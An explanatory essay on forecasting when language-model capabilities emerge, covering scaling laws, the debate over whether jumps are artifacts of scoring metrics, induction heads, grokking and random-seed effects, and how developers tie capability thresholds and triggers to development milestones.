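# Predicting when AI capabilities emerge, and setting development milestones by those predictions

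## What emergence means and what a prediction of it must say

Large language models are computer programs that learn from text and then write it. As developers spend more on training them, some measurements improve smoothly, along curves that researchers can predict. Particular skills have appeared far less evenly. In the standard example, small models got almost every three-digit addition problem wrong, while much larger ones got most of them right. Researchers call the appearance of such a skill emergence. Developers want to predict it because a new skill can be dangerous as well as commercially useful, and safeguards take time to build.

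### Training, loss and scaling

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network a huge amount of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He regards most other techniques in the field as ways to harness what pretraining produces.

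The loss measures how bad the predictions are. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p. The pretraining loss is the average over text that the developer kept out of training. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

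Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. The stage can be long. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, designed the process for MAI-Thinking-1 to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps.

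Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for pretraining compute, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 13 billion parameters that reads 300 billion tokens therefore needs about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Developers test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the percentage of exactly right answers.

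Loss falls with compute in a regular way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the basic scaling law, which in slightly different letters is

L(C) = L₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ

Here L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, a sets the size of the excess above it, and b determines how fast that excess shrinks as compute grows. The constants in this example are round numbers that don't come from any real model: L₀ = 1.5, b = 0.1, and a = 1, with compute measured in units of 10²² operations.

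| Compute (operations) | Excess over the floor | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.00 | 2.50 | 8% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.63 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.40 | 1.90 | 15% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by 0.63, so the first lowers the loss by 0.37 and the next by only 0.23. Halving the excess takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the compute. On logarithmic axes, the excess falls along a straight line with slope −b. This makes extrapolation tempting, because someone with a few models trained on little compute can extend the line to predict the loss of a model trained on much more.

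Exponents this small are realistic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential study of such laws for text, reported exponents of about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. But the law is a fit to observations, and its slope can differ between experimental regimes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

### Where the idea of emergence comes from

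George Henry Lewes coined the term "emergence" in 1877, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). AI researchers borrowed a later version of the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that knowing the laws that govern the parts is not enough to reconstruct the whole, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". He illustrated this with a series of molecules. Ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, turns inside out some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has a similar shape and twice the weight, does so at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never flips and so keeps its handedness. The same laws of physics govern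 all these molecules, but handedness becomes a fixed property once the molecules are large enough.

Fifty years later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to scale in AI. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concludes that nobody can therefore predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. As models get larger, their scores stay near chance up to some critical size and then rise well above chance.

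"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots scores on an arithmetic benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication against training compute, with a separate model at each point. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 family stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jump at 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA family jump at 10²³ operations, in the version with 68 billion parameters. The paper also shows how easily people can misread a failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, without the redesign they had proposed.

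This definition contains two claims, absence and unpredictability, and the second does not follow from the first. A score that stays at zero gives no trend to extrapolate, but another measurement of the same small models might. Defining emergence as unpredictable would also rule out forecasting it by definition, so it is better to test predictability by experiment. A capability is something a system can do at a stated level on a stated kind of task, and emergence is the appearance of a capability that smaller, earlier or less trained versions of the system lacked.

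In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to borrowing the term from physics at all. They argue that in the physicists' sense, a system has emergent properties when it reorganises so that a new and simpler description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does for water without tracking the molecules. The reorganisation need not be sudden, and a jump in a benchmark score is not evidence of it. This seems right about the physics. But a developer who wonders whether a model can break into a bank needs to know about its behaviour, whatever reorganisation produces it, and the definition from Wei and colleagues is the most used in the literature, according to Berti and colleagues.

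### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A few months before Wei's paper, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described the same facts as a paradox. Developers could forecast a large model's loss well enough to justify the cost of training it, but not which specific abilities it would have. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8 percent and the 175-billion version 80 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test over 57 subjects where guessing earns 25 percent, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30 percent below 6 billion parameters and 60 percent at 280 billion.

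The two halves of the paradox are compatible because the loss is an average over everything in the text. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the conditions on a given day. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.1, which raises the probability of the right answer from 5 percent to 90. This lowers the overall loss by about 0.000003, which is too little to see on a plot.

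Both papers are now dated. A later dispute over scoring rules has cast doubt on how sudden many of the jumps were, and Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted simple power laws to benchmark accuracy itself. The systems have also changed since Wei and colleagues concentrated on pretrained models, for which compute was a fair summary of scale. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively.

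The old tension remains. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes him and adds that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, had hardly improved on it in pretraining.

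### Three meanings of "when"

People who ask when a capability will appear may mean at what model size, at what point in a single training run, or on what date. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others.

The question about size is which model, in a family that a developer builds to one recipe, will be the first to have the capability. The answer depends as much on the recipe as on the capability. LaMDA needed about five times GPT-3's compute to do the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability emerges is "not an immutable property" of the ability, since better data, for example, can lower it.

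Within a single training run, the developer saves copies of the model and asks at which step the capability appears, which matters to anyone who might want to pause the run. Ganguli and colleagues note that sudden gains of this sort also occur on algorithmic tasks, where they are called grokking. Asking at which step a capability appears is different from asking at which model size it appears, even though compute grows with both. The published figures for GPT-3 imply, by the 6ND rule, that the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions each trained on about 300 billion tokens. The larger model had therefore used as much compute after about 22 billion tokens as the smaller one used in its whole training. There is no reason to assume that the larger model, so early in its training, could do the same arithmetic as the finished smaller one.

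Predicting the date when a capability will emerge also requires predicting what people will decide, such as how much money to raise, which methods to try and when to start. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out data from the company's codebase. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone who extrapolated the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have expected a further drop of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but at the new rate it takes under eight months. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that explanation, but grants that the held-out data set is small. A scaling law could hold perfectly through such an acceleration,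 because it doesn't specify when anything will happen.

### What a usable forecast contains

A checkable prediction names a capability, a level of performance, the point at which the model will reach it, and a degree of uncertainty. An example is "There is a 70 percent chance that the next model in this family, at 10²⁵ operations of pretraining, will solve at least half of this benchmark's problems at the first attempt." A claim such as "The next model will be much better at mathematics" is hardly a forecast, since almost any outcome could be taken to confirm it.

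People most often leave out the required level of performance, and it makes a large difference. If the standard is beating chance, three-digit addition emerged in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where the model got 8 percent of sums right. Only the 175-billion-parameter version, which took about 13 times the compute to train, meets a standard of four sums in five.

Even well-informed predictions can lack most of the parts they need. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. This prediction gives a range of loss but no date, and Pachocki says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

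A record of forecasts can be scored on lead time, calibration and false alarms. Lead time is the time between the warning and the capability's arrival, and it has to exceed the time a response takes. If new safeguards need three months' work, a reliable warning one month ahead is of little use. Calibration compares the stated probabilities with what happened. Of the capabilities a forecaster gave an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent should arrive. A false alarm is a warning of a capability that does not arrive.

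A forecaster can do well on one of these measures without helping anyone. Someone who warns of danger before every training run will never miss a dangerous capability, but will raise a great many false alarms. Someone who knows that half of such capabilities emerge can say "50 percent" each time and be perfectly calibrated, without telling a developer anything about the specific model.

There are also very few events to score. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an 80 percent chance in each of 13 independent cases, one for each model in OpenAI's series, nine or fewer of the predicted capabilities will arrive about a quarter of the time by luck alone. An overconfident forecaster could easily produce the same record.

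### Thresholds, triggers, criteria and milestones

Developers base decisions on forecasts, and the terms for those decisions are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer worries that its models will learn to break into computer networks. It decides that a model needs more than ordinary security if it can break into a small company's network without human help. That ability is a capability threshold, a level of capability that obliges the developer to act, in this case by better protecting the model's parameters against theft.

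The developer will test for this whenever training compute has quadrupled since the last test or six months have passed. Either event is a trigger, which causes a test but has no bearing on its result. The test consists of 50 practice networks, and the pass or fail criterion is whether the model breaks into ten or more, which the developer will treat as crossing the threshold. The developer also resolves to start no larger training run until an outside team has spent a month trying to steal the parameters and failed. This result is a milestone, which marks the end of one stage of development and permits the next.

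A high score on the practice networks is bad news here, while success against the outside team is good news, so "it passed the test" is unclear unless the reader knows which test. Dates need particular care. Six months is a sensible trigger, but if it replaces the milestone, the larger run will begin after six months even if nobody has shown that the parameters are safe.

Pachocki's proposal, in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, has a threshold and a milestone but no date. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The limit serves as a capability threshold, although it is based mainly on a loss and isn't defined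 by any specific capability. The proposal still lacks a pass or fail criterion. Pachocki wants an industry standard to specify concretely what developers would have to achieve before going further.

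## How scoring rules can make steady progress look sudden

A typical test of three-digit addition gives a model a point only if every digit of its answer is right, so an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this kind of scoring accounts for many of the jumps that researchers had reported. In their view, the models improve steadily, and the progress looks sudden because of the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score.

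### Deriving a jump from a smooth curve

Suppose that a model's loss on the tokens of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows, so that p, the probability of the right token, rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. The probability that it gets them all right, and so earns the point, is

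exact-match score = p × p × … × p = pᴸ

A gentler metric counts the wrong tokens, of which there are L(1 − p) on average. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics behave very differently:

| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

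The improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. The improvement from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many errors but adds 49 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the model learned the task between the second row and the third.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. The model in the first row gets one answer in a thousand right, so it will score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten. Testers need many more questions, or many attempts at each, to tell such a model from one that can't do the task at all. Researchers also tend to have few large models to test, so the steep part of the curve falls between two data points.

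*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that any gradually rising quantity will produce a jump in the score if the score records only whether the quantity has passed a cutoff. The jump is evidence about the metric and about where the quantity crossed the cutoff, but it doesn't imply that the quantity itself changed abruptly.

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent and equally likely throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false and use it as an approximation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows the direction in which it can fail. The paper first rearranges the formula to solve for task length. A model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at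 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

In one experiment, models kept a running total of numbers, looking up each one in a list supplied in the prompt. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect at the first step, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes had fallen below 50%. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the transcript. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. For models like the others, accuracy on the first step greatly overestimates performance on a long task.

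### The tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. When the models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, exact-match scores jumped for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By that metric, the models improved smoothly with size. With extra test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match, and scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts.

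These results support the formula, but with only four models, they are weak evidence that the curve is smooth. Most of the improvement in three-digit addition happened between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and the test included no models in that range.

The metric also cannot fully explain GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters. If the formula holds, the loss per answer token must have fallen by a factor of ln 0.08 / ln 0.8, or about 11, whatever the value of L. Loss on ordinary text falls much more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, so a model 13 times larger has a loss only 18 percent lower. That reduction would have raised the score from 8 percent to about 13. The scoring rule can therefore explain why small models seemed unable to add, but not why larger ones improved so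 quickly.

The researchers then ran a wider test on BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an emergence score, which is roughly the total change in performance divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which awards a point if the model gives the right option the highest probability.

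The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't account for how often testers use each metric. If most tasks use those two metrics, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also question the emergence criterion, which required the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median difference. Still, some jumps are probably due to chance. With about 40 metrics per task and ten model families, BIG-bench has nearly 90,000 combinations of task, metric and model family in which a jump could appear.

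Schaeffer and colleagues ran a cleaner test by rescoring fixed outputs from Google's LaMDA models. The jumps in multiple-choice grade disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the truth.

The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of emergence. They first tested autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs called CIFAR100. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. In two further experiments, networks classified handwritten characters (the Omniglot set) and handwritten digits (MNIST). Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with size, but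 the ability seemed to emerge abruptly when a network had to get several images right, up to five, to earn a point.

The image experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump even when the model's ability doesn't jump, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model. The researchers say only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages.

### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

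Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one with the same loss.

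On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

To find out whether right-or-wrong marking was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which averages 0.25 for a model that guesses. It stayed flat and then rose at the same point as accuracy. The second was the Brier score. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each of the four options and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so a lower score is better.

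The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but this is not good evidence for the mirage explanation, because a model can improve its score just by becoming less overconfident. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the others, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 percent on every question scores 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Real progress starts below 0.75, and the models got there only once the loss had fallen below 2.2.

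Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA result. They suspect that the published Brier scores were averages over the options in each question. If so, only the largest LaMDA did better than chance on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curves hid a jump. The inference is reasonable but depends on their guess about how the scores were normalised.

The curve in Du and colleagues' data still bends, but scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. This bend is still a problem for forecasting because the flat stretch before it gives no sign of where it will come. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't transfer to other developers' models, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses across different training corpora.

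Other studies also find that changing the scoring rule can smooth out jumps, though not on every task. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) scored 56 models with a variant of the Brier score based only on the correct option's share of the probability. The jump on a Persian question-answering task became smooth, but those on MMLU and arithmetic remained. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks among the tasks that stay discontinuous.

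Wu and Lo also offer an explanation for the flat stretch, based on sorting the questions by difficulty. Among the smaller models, performance on hard questions first got worse with scale, while performance on easy ones first improved and then declined. These trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to improve again. One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be a sensible choice without the "doesn't", and only 18 percent to the correct answer. A model that has learned some physics but still overlooks negation can do worse than one that guesses at random.

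The answer format could also help make progress look sudden. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) compares two ways of running a multiple-choice test, one where the model picks a letter and one where it produces the answer without seeing the options. The second tracked progress during pretraining more reliably. An MMLU curve might therefore stay flat partly because the model knows some answers but hasn't learned to choose letters. This can't fully explain Du's result, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

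The choice of metric explains some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, reaches the same conclusion and adds that sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics within single training runs. Nobody yet has a general way to determine which jumps in behaviour correspond to a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, locates emergence in those internal changes and therefore thinks the debate over metrics misses the point. The debate still matters to developers who have only test scores and need to interpret them.

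### A chain of steps that breaks at the last one

If scores jump suddenly because a model must get every step right, it should help to examine the individual steps. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, did this with a benchmark of 100 questions they created to test multi-step reasoning that draws on Korean cultural knowledge. Half the questions require a date in the lunar calendar, and the other half require a person's zodiac sign, which the model must work out from clues such as Korean age conventions and forms of polite speech. The program that generates the questions also produces a step-by-step solution to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each model's answer with that solution and identified the first wrong step.

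Of the 20 models tested, the weaker ones scored close to zero overall and the best, OpenAI's o1, scored 45 percent. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores at each step, leaving out the top five models, and used it to predict their scores. The predictions were accurate at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. The researchers suggest that errors accumulate along the chain, and that progress would look steady throughout if the steps were smaller.

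Their own figures fit that explanation poorly. For the 50 zodiac questions, the percentages they publish translate into these counts:

| Model | Correct up to the last step | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 |
| o1 | 28 | 28 |

The first column of counts includes only questions on which the model had made no mistake so far, so earlier errors can't explain what happens next. The last step is a simple division, yet EXAONE failed it 10 times out of 11 and o1 never did. The weaker models may have been unable to do the division, or GPT-4o may have missed some of their earlier mistakes and attributed the wrong answer to the last step. The counts are too small to tell which. The study does show that splitting a task into steps doesn't necessarily remove the jump.

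The study's compute threshold for the jump, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, also calls for caution. Qwen2.5-14B is already past the jump, but its training took only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND rule, the study's stated method.

### When only the complete answer counts

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, accepts that some jumps look smooth under another metric but doubts that this matters much. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he writes that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. He thinks a smooth metric would matter if it could predict scores on the all-or-nothing metric, but he had then seen no substantial evidence that it could.

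*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced how multiple-choice scores are calculated from a model's probabilities, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. But a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the other options. When the correct answer's probability was measured as a share of the total for all the options, only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75.

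Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40 percent. It gets the question right if it gives the other three 20 percent each, but wrong if it puts all 60 percent on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well, question by question. The Brier score, which is continuous, didn't restore the lost correlation, and this weakens the 2023 paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting.

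Steady progress on tasks with many steps can also be hard to measure. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares a model to an athlete in training whose jumps get steadily higher while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Measuring the height of the jumps makes the success predictable. But the post argues that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the work into simpler, predictable parts until a model has done it, so there is no equivalent of jump height to measure beforehand.

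Even a developer who knows the steps needs a very precise forecast. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 50 steps and a single error ruins the attempt. Suppose also that the developer expects its next model to get each step right between 92 and 98 percent of the time. That would be a good forecast of a smooth metric, but by the pᴸ formula, the model's chance of breaking in could be anywhere from 1.5 to 36 percent.

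## Abrupt changes during training and the role of chance in their timing

A plot of test scores against model size doesn't show how each model changes during training. Researchers can study how a skill forms by saving copies of a model as it trains and examining their internals. They have done this most thoroughly for two transitions, the formation of induction heads and grokking, mostly in 2022 and 2023.

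### Induction heads

Almost all language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers that each contain attention heads. At every position in a text, a head gives weights to the earlier positions and brings information forward from those with the largest weights. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next.

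*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursleys" recurs. The model splits the name into tokens, the last two of which are "urs" and "leys". When the name first appears, a previous-token head in a lower layer records at the position of "leys" that the previous token was "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head in a higher layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token, which is the position of "leys", and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

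An induction head needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a standard model with only one layer can't have an induction head. The previous-token head has to form before an induction head can work. Its formation is therefore a precursor, a measurable change inside a model that comes before a capability appears.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at intervals during training. They measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model gains from the earlier part of a text, by how much lower its loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was under 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there, whatever the size of the model. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical correct token is about 1.5 times as probable late in the text as early on.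 Induction heads formed in the same window, which for a large model comes 1 or 2 percent of the way through training.

Loss is a continuous metric, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't have caused this jump. The change even shows as a bump in the overall loss curve, because repeated text is so common. Some predictions got worse. For example, when "Mrs Potter" first appeared in the passage, the model predicted another "Mrs Dursley".

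To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from another layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not try removing them from their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test somewhat, using an artificial prediction task. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance.

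### Grokking and the progress beneath it

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite abruptly, learns the general rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum that reaches it, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

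The trained network adds numbers by treating them as rotations. If a full turn has 113 steps, then 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 50 is 50/113. Together they make one full turn plus 37/113, which points to 37. The network does this at five different speeds, or key frequencies, and picks the answer that fits all five. When the researchers removed those five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing the other 95 percent of frequencies improved performance slightly.

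This gave them two ways to track the rule as it formed. The restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the key frequencies, and it falls as the rotation method takes shape. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed from the output, and it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

| Epochs | Visible from outside | Visible inside |
|---|---|---|
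| 0 to 1,400 | The network learns the training pairs only | It makes no use of the key frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Training and test loss stay flat | Restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | The network sheds its memorised answers |

Weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, appears to cause the change. Rotation solves the task with smaller parameters than memorising does, so once the network can use rotation, weight decay removes the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

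For about 8,000 epochs, the network was approaching the rule with no sign of this in its test results. The right measurements could have shown that the transition was coming, but Nanda and colleagues had them only because they had analysed the finished network and knew its five frequencies. They write that they still had no way to predict when the transition would happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism, then apply them to copies saved earlier in training.

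In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found hidden progress in an even simpler task. The network receives a string of bits, for example 50, and must classify the number of ones among three of them as odd or even, without being given the positions of those three. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a network that has identified only two of the correct bits still does no better than chance. Accuracy therefore stays near 50 percent for most of training and then rises sharply.

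The network appears to make gradual progress during the plateau rather than guess at random until it gets lucky. With random guessing, the chance of success would be the same at every step and some runs would succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The parameters also moved steadily away from their starting values throughout the plateau. For an idealised network, the researchers proved that training gradually strengthens the right bits, even though the error stays at or above 49 percent for nearly all the time it takes to reach a solution.

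Some runs took far longer than others, but runs that began with the same parameters took about equally long, even when they saw different examples. The seed, the random starting point, therefore determined much of the timing.

### A smooth chance that looks like a jump

If the random seed affects when a model learns a skill, it can also determine whether the model learns it before training ends. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two distinct clusters, models that could handle the longer numbers and models that mostly couldn't. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, while the most common score jumped.

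This can mislead. In an invented example, a run that learns a certain skill scores 80 on a benchmark, and a run that doesn't scores 0. The chance of learning the skill rises steadily with model size. Two developers follow the same recipe, and each trains one model at every size.

| Model size | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many runs | Developer A's run | Developer B's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
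| 1 | 10% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| 4 | 70% | 56 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 72 | 80 | 80 |

The average rises by 16 points at every step, but neither developer can see this, because every run scores either 0 or 80. A will report that the skill emerges at size 3, and B at size 5. With these odds, a developer who trains one model per size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump, and a 41 percent chance of seeing a larger model lack the skill that a smaller one had. Training more models helps only slowly, since ten runs at size 3 will still produce three or fewer successes about one time in six.

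This explanation differs from the one about scoring rules because each model really has the skill or lacks it. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the exact-match score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the two clusters remained.

A network can still be too small to succeed in any run. One-layer networks never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, at three layers. Most runs succeeded only when the networks were larger still, so a developer who ran each size once would probably have overestimated the minimum size.

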